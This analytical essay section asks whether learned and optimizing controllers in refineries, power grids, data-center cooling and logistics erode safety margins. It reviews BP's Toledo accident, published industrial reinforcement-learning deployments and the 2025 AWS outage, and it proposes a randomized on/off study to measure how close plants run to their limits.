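BP's refinery at Toledo is the hardest case for the claim. BP also owned the Texas City refinery, and the CSB compared the two accidents in detail. In both, a tower overflowed into a vessel not meant to receive so much liquid. Neither tower had an automatic control to prevent overfilling or a display comparing the flow in with the flow out, and operators at both sites lacked an approved procedure for what they were doing. BP had closed all the recommendations the CSB made to it after Texas City.

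The level gauge on Toledo's tower was calibrated for the right liquid, unlike the one at Texas City. Toledo's tower still overflowed, and an operator had silenced its high-level alarms.

Toledo had also had a warning in 2019, when naphtha overflowed into the same fuel-gas vessel. Investigators at the refinery made two recommendations, both about a blockage in other equipment and neither about the overflow. BP already had the knowledge needed to prevent the deaths. One of its own safety booklets described a 1984 explosion in Singapore, which happened when workers tried to drain a fuel-gas system that had filled with liquid during an upset.

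An independent panel examined safety culture at BP's five US refineries in 2007 and found it weak at Toledo. Hourly workers there widely believed that production came before process safety, though senior managers said it did not. The panel recommended regular anonymous surveys, but BP told the CSB that it knew of no assessment of process safety culture at Toledo since then. California requires its refineries to do such assessments.

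One company with two notorious accidents is not a fair sample of the industry, and the CSB investigates failures, not well-run plants. Still, the case shows that "refinery culture" can't be relied on as a general safeguard, because culture differed between companies, between refineries and even between the managers and operators of one refinery. The reassuring argument is stronger when it rests on barriers that work even if the culture is poor, such as an independent trip that nobody in the control room can turn off.

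### Are grid operators more cautious than refiners?

Grid operators are probably more cautious in daily operation. The three parallel lines in the earlier example could carry 300 MW together, but operators limit them to 200 MW in case one fails. They give up a third of the capacity every hour of the year to guard against a failure that may happen once in several years. No refinery rule requires a comparable reserve.

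Grid operators also have a long record with optimizers of their own. In markets such as PJM's, software recalculates the cheapest combination of generators about every five minutes, and its constraints include the flows that would follow a failure:

minimize total cost, subject to: flow on each line after any single listed failure ≤ that line's emergency limit

The optimizer can push operation up to the limit, as MPC does, but the limit already includes the reserve, and the operator is not free to remove that reserve for profit. This is a closer precedent for AI on the grid than anything in a refinery.

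Utilities have been much less cautious about new customers, connecting thousands of megawatts of data centers before anyone had adequate models of how the centers would react to a fault. Grid operators have long held reserves against the sudden loss of their largest generator. But in May 2026, almost two years after 1,500 MW of demand disappeared in Virginia, NERC was still recommending that they identify their largest credible loss of demand in the same way. This is partly because utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers who ask for power, and they had no national standard to hold those customers to.

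Once the danger was obvious, the rules came fairly quickly. NERC's standards committee authorized work on the computing-load standards on March 18, 2026, and the filing followed about eight months later. This weakens Rathwell's argument that regulation takes too long to be practical, though other projects are evidence for it. In August the same committee stopped twelve lower-priority projects, one of them begun in 2017, planning to reconsider them under a new process. Several of the twelve concerned the accuracy of planners' models of generators and inverters.

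The warning argument depends on newer systems having weaker protection than refineries. This is mostly false for the ordinary operation of a high-voltage grid, but true for the large loads now connecting to the grid and for most supply chains, where the firm that saves money by cutting its reserves usually decides for itself how much to keep.

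## What have learned controllers shown in practice?

Some owners have already let learned controllers decide how close to a limit their equipment runs. Where they have published results, those can replace the analogy with older refinery controllers. Process plants offer the closest test, because their equipment, operators and shutdown systems are much like those in the refinery record, and the main difference is the controller.

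Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) still described the use of reinforcement learning in process plants as niche. In the paper's assessment, machine learning was most widely used in industry to estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly. Companies have since announced several larger projects.

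| Plant | What the software does | Time in service | Fallback | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic cracker at an unnamed refinery | Sets feed rate and reactor temperature | Not stated | Not stated | Vendor |
| Big West Oil refinery, Utah | Runs columns and a catalytic cracker within limits set by staff | Not stated | Operators can switch it off | Refiner and vendor |
| ENEOS Materials chemical plant, Japan | Moves two valves on a distillation column | Since January 2022 | Fixed limits, alarms, interlocks, return to ordinary control | Owner and vendor |
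| Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Controls the removal of acid gases | Announced October 2025 | The plant's existing safety functions | Vendor |
| Borouge petrochemical complex, United Arab Emirates | Predicts upsets, recommends responses and automates some | Trials from 2025 | Not stated | Owner and vendor |

Every account comes from a company with an interest in success, so abandoned projects are probably missing.

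### Neural networks on refinery units

The two refinery projects use software from Imubit, a Houston company. One neural network learns from years of plant data to predict how the unit responds. A second network, the controller, then learns on this simulated unit to make as much money as possible within the limits. Once trained, the controller sends new setpoints to the real unit every few minutes, through the existing MPC or directly to the basic control system.

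*AI Platform for Industrial Coordinated Operating Strategies* (Tan, 2026), a July presentation by an Imubit engineer, counts more than 250 applications. It describes only about 100 as closed loop, meaning that the software acts without waiting for approval, and the oldest has run for about seven years. If Imubit installed those 100 at a steady pace and all are still running, they have run for about 350 controller-years in total. Even with no accidents in that time, the 3/N rule would only show that the accident rate was below about one per 117 controller-years. The presentation gives no accident count, so it does not support even that.

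The cracker in Hwang and Mukund's *FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence* (2022) processes 90,000 to 105,000 barrels a day. Planners had chosen its targets once a week, usually favoring more feed over more complete conversion. Staff then adjusted the existing controller's limits by hand, and did so conservatively, according to Hwang and Mukund. The neural network cut the feed to make room for a higher reactor temperature, which the weekly plan would not have done. Hwang and Mukund put the gain at $0.53 a barrel.

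The controller's limits included a minimum pressure difference across the slide valves, the type of valve that failed at Torrance. To judge safety, it would be useful to know how close the pressure difference came to that minimum before and after the change, but the published gain is in dollars.

The clearest figures on safety margins come from Big West Oil, in an account by Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit in the trade journal PTQ (2025). Diesel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapor can ignite, must be above a specified minimum. The refinery had kept it 5–10°F above that minimum because a column often flooded with liquid and the measurements were unreliable. The new software estimated the flash point continuously and held it steadier, so operators lowered the target by about 4–5°F.

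Buenemann, a marketing manager at Imubit, gives different numbers for the same refinery, a buffer cut from 5 degrees to 3. On either account, at least 40% of the buffer has gone. To know whether the diesel is now more likely to fail its specification, we would also need the size of the swings. Suppose the standard deviation was 2.5 degrees when the buffer was 5:

| | Buffer | Standard deviation | Chance of missing the specification |
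|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 2.5 | 2.3% |
| After, if the swings shrank by 40% | 3 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| After, if they shrank by only 20% | 3 | 2.0 | 6.7% |

Neither account gives the standard deviation. The limit also protects product quality, not the equipment, so the case shows that an owner chose to operate closer to the limit for profit, but not that the refinery became more dangerous.

A conventional optimizer can have the same effect. Confair and Berrios-Soto describe software that used process models to coordinate several units at LyondellBasell's Houston refinery, which they don't present as a learned controller. After it was introduced, every tank met its specification but ran closer to it. The pressure on margin at Big West therefore probably came from optimizing against a limit rather than from the kind of model the optimizer used.

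Learned models also go out of date. Imubit's controller on Big West's cracker initially raised the yield of liquid products by 0.6%, but the improvement slowed after changes upstream altered the feed, and the companies retrained the controller. Buenemann describes it as pushing "right up against" the limits of downstream equipment. If its predictions become less accurate while it operates that close to the limits, it is more likely to exceed them.

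The same kind of model can help staff anticipate a limit that approaches slowly. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes furnaces whose tubes run hotter as deposits build up inside them. The model forecasts the rise in tube temperature and how many days remain before the furnace must stop for cleaning. Staff could use the forecast to reduce the heat early, or to run the furnace harder until the last safe day.

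### Four years on a distillation column

The longest well-described case is at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a Yokogawa presentation, reports that earlier attempts with MPC and rule-based automation had failed.

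Yokogawa's software learned the task on a simulator built from plant data, in 30 to 40 rounds of practice. For the next six months it only gave advice, which operators reviewed and entered by hand. It then ran the valves by itself for 35 days from January 17, 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Control Global reports that by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Chai counts three years of full operation, perhaps starting from the formal adoption.

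The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam. According to a footnote in the Yokogawa (2023) announcement, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant's steam use. The result also can't show whether the software is better than a well-tuned MPC, because the plant had no working MPC on those valves.

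The accounts also disagree about how well the model worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement presents it as robust because the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, engineers did more to keep the controller working than the announcement suggests.

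Plant staff report that the level stays within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%. They give no earlier figure, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also do not say how far the target is from the levels at which the column would flood or run dry. This matters because a controller could hold the level steady at a target that leaves little margin for an unexpected disturbance.

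The safeguards are easier to assess, and they closely resemble those around MPC. Rule-based limits restrict the software, the plant's alarms and interlocks still work, and operators can return to ordinary control. During the 35-day test, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, but operators may be growing less able to take over. The valves need an adjustment every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and an operator who joined after 2022 may have made very few by hand.

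### A gas plant and a control room

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili plant, where several learned controllers together control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so the amine can be reused. In early results, the process used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

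Some of that amine may have been a reserve that let the plant handle a sudden rise in acid gas. With less amine circulating, the plant has less time to react. If the controller reacts faster than operators did, the lower circulation may still be safe. To check, engineers would need to know how large a rise the plant could handle before and after the controller took over, and Yokogawa has not published those figures.

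The software at Borouge's complex in Ruwais is meant to gain warning time rather than save material. Honeywell (2026) reports that in several pilots its system made predictions an average of 5–10 minutes before alarm incidents. Borouge's January statement, in *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility* (2026), described efficiency gains of up to 20% only as potential.

Five extra minutes would be a real help to an operator facing a filling tank. However, Honeywell also expects the system to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants. If a company then cuts staff so that one person looks after twice as much equipment, the added work will use up some of the extra time. A fair test would measure how long operators take to respond after staffing has changed.

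### Data-center cooling

Google first used neural networks to recommend cooling settings, and in 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that this had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Two years later Google let the software control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the combination that would use the least energy within the safety limits. Average energy savings reached about 30% within months.

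Google put checks around the software. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, and the local control system compared the rest with limits set by operators. If the software failed, ordinary rules took over, and operators could take over at any time. Google also deliberately restricted the software to a narrower operating range than necessary, accepting smaller savings to keep some margin, but did not publish how much.

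A separate Google project, described by Nevena Lazic and colleagues in 2018, came closer to refinery practice. Its controller managed the air on a server floor. It learned a simple linear model from a few hours of cautious experiments, much like a step test, and then used MPC to choose its moves, which shows that a controller can be both learned and MPC. It cost less to run than the PID loops it replaced.

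Later published savings have often been smaller. In 2022 DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities. In 2024 Meta reported that reinforcement learning had cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot at its data centers.

Energy savings alone can't show what happened to margin, because some savings increase it. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Replacing one fan at full speed with two at half speed moves the same air for about a quarter of the power:

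2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

If one of the two fails, the other can speed up and carry the whole load. An optimizer that finds this solution saves 75% of the energy and leaves the hall better protected. One that lets the hall run warmer also saves energy, but shortens the time before the servers overheat if cooling fails. Both would appear in a report only as lower energy use.

### Power grids

Most published uses of AI on grids, like those that Wilden reports, do not control the grid. An early example was Google's wind power forecasts, which DeepMind described in 2019. A neural network predicted the output of 700 MW of wind farms 36 hours ahead, and a model recommended how much power to promise the grid a day in advance. DeepMind estimated that this raised the value of the power by about 20%, compared with making no such promises. If the forecast is wrong, other generators have to make up the difference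 from the grid's reserve.

The US Energy Department now funds more ambitious tools through its Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research with AI. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that these tools are meant to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and help operators in real time. Faster connection studies could affect margin without controlling anything, because the studies determine how much new load a grid accepts. Funding doesn't show that a tool works, so the projects will need field results before anyone can conclude much about their effect on margin.

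There is less evidence on direct control, and most of it comes from simulations. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents keep a simulated grid working by switching lines and substation connections. In 2020, Ruisheng Diao and colleagues described a reinforcement-learning prototype in a control center in China's Jiangsu province. It took a snapshot of the real grid every five minutes and calculated how to correct voltages and reduce losses without overloading lines. The published tests were calculations on those snapshots, so they show that the software could find good settings for a real grid, but not what would happen after years of using them.

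### Warehouses and stock

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, along with DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating the fleet's movements. The company expected DeepFleet to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Part of the fleet's safety margin is free floor space. Robots that take shorter routes may leave more of it, or they may crowd into the same aisles, where one breakdown blocks many others. A drop in travel time wouldn't show which had happened. A better measure would be how many robots stop when one fails at a busy time.

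Stock control has better evidence because the margin is the stock itself, which firms count every day. Meng Qi and colleagues ran a field experiment with the Chinese retailer JD.com, published in 2023, in which a neural network directly set reorder quantities. The network reduced both the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out, compared with the company's existing method.

This is the favorable result we would expect if the reassuring argument is right. The retailer had less margin and fewer failures because better decisions put the stock where customers needed it. The result applies to ordinary demand. If a port closes for a month, total stock matters more than how well the retailer distributed it, and a field experiment is unlikely to include such a closure.

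### An outage caused by ordinary automation

Automation can cause large failures without learning anything. On October 19 and 20, 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing provider, disrupted banks, games, messaging and many other services around the world. The outage centered on AWS data centers in northern Virginia. A timing fault in conventional software caused it, and no learned controller was involved.

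According to Amazon's own account, the fault was in a system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program wrote plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, each in a different location for safety, put the plans into effect. The failure had four steps:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
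2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy finally finished and overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its check was by then out of date.
4. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in the region.

The deletion also left the system in a state that the automation could not repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, which took more than two and a half hours. Recovery then overloaded the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It had lost its connections to many of them and fell further behind as it tried to reconnect them all at once. Full recovery came more than 14 hours after the outage began.

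This system also had a margin, which was the time between finishing an update and the moment another copy would treat that update's plan as old enough to delete. The margin was presumably large on a normal day. Comparing each day's longest update with the age at which plans were deleted would have shown how large the margin was and whether it was shrinking. In its account, Amazon calls the delays unusually high but gives no figures.

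The outage shows the risks of sharing automation across many services and of backups that can interfere with one another. It is not evidence that learned controllers are more dangerous than other software. If anything, it shows that comparing the two requires counting the failures of ordinary automation too.

### How to measure margin erosion

Of the physical systems described here, only Big West's has published figures for how close it ran to a limit before and after the change of controller, and that limit is a product specification. None of the published results makes the same comparison for a safety limit. The comparison would not be difficult to measure, and data-center cooling is a good example.

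The owner would first record several months of operation without the learned controller. After installing it, they would switch it on and off in randomly chosen blocks of a few days, so that weather and computing load affected both conditions equally. They would ignore the first hours of each block while the system settled. They would also log the limits throughout, because raising a limit by 2 degrees creates 2 degrees of apparent margin. The readings should come from sensors that the controller doesn't use.

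For each day, the owner would record the closest approach to the limit, because an average can hide a dangerous hour. They would also convert distance into time:

time to limit = distance to limit / rate of change after a standard failure

Engineers could find the rate by switching off one chiller with a spare ready, measuring the first few minutes of warming, and then turning the chiller back on.

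The owner would then need to repeat the measurements years later. In this invented example, the controller is harmless in its first year. In the second, the owner sees how smoothly the hall runs and removes half of the stored chilled water:

| | Before installation | Year 1, controller on | Year 3, controller on | Year 3, controller off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling energy (before = 100) | 100 | 85 | 80 | 95 |
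| Average distance below the limit | 8°C | 8°C | 8°C | 8°C |
| Time to limit if the largest chiller fails | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The thermometer shows no change in three years, although the time to respond has halved. Switching the controller off in year 3 would not reveal this loss of margin either, because the water is missing whether the controller is on or off. Only a comparison with the original record would reveal it, and someone would still have to work out how far the controller's success had led to the decision about the water.

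A study like this needs far less time than one that waits for accidents. A common rule of thumb for the number of days needed in each condition is:

days = 16 × (standard deviation / change to detect)²

If the closest approach varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2°C, the owner needs about 64 days with the controller on and 64 with it off to detect a change of 1°C reliably. That is about four months, but six might be more realistic, because a day that resembles the one before it adds less information. A refinery could use the same design for a furnace temperature or the pressure difference across a slide valve, and also count how often the shutdown system had to act.

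Companies that report energy savings already have much of the data, because they must have compared operation with and without the controller. Logs of a cooling system's electricity use normally include its temperatures too.
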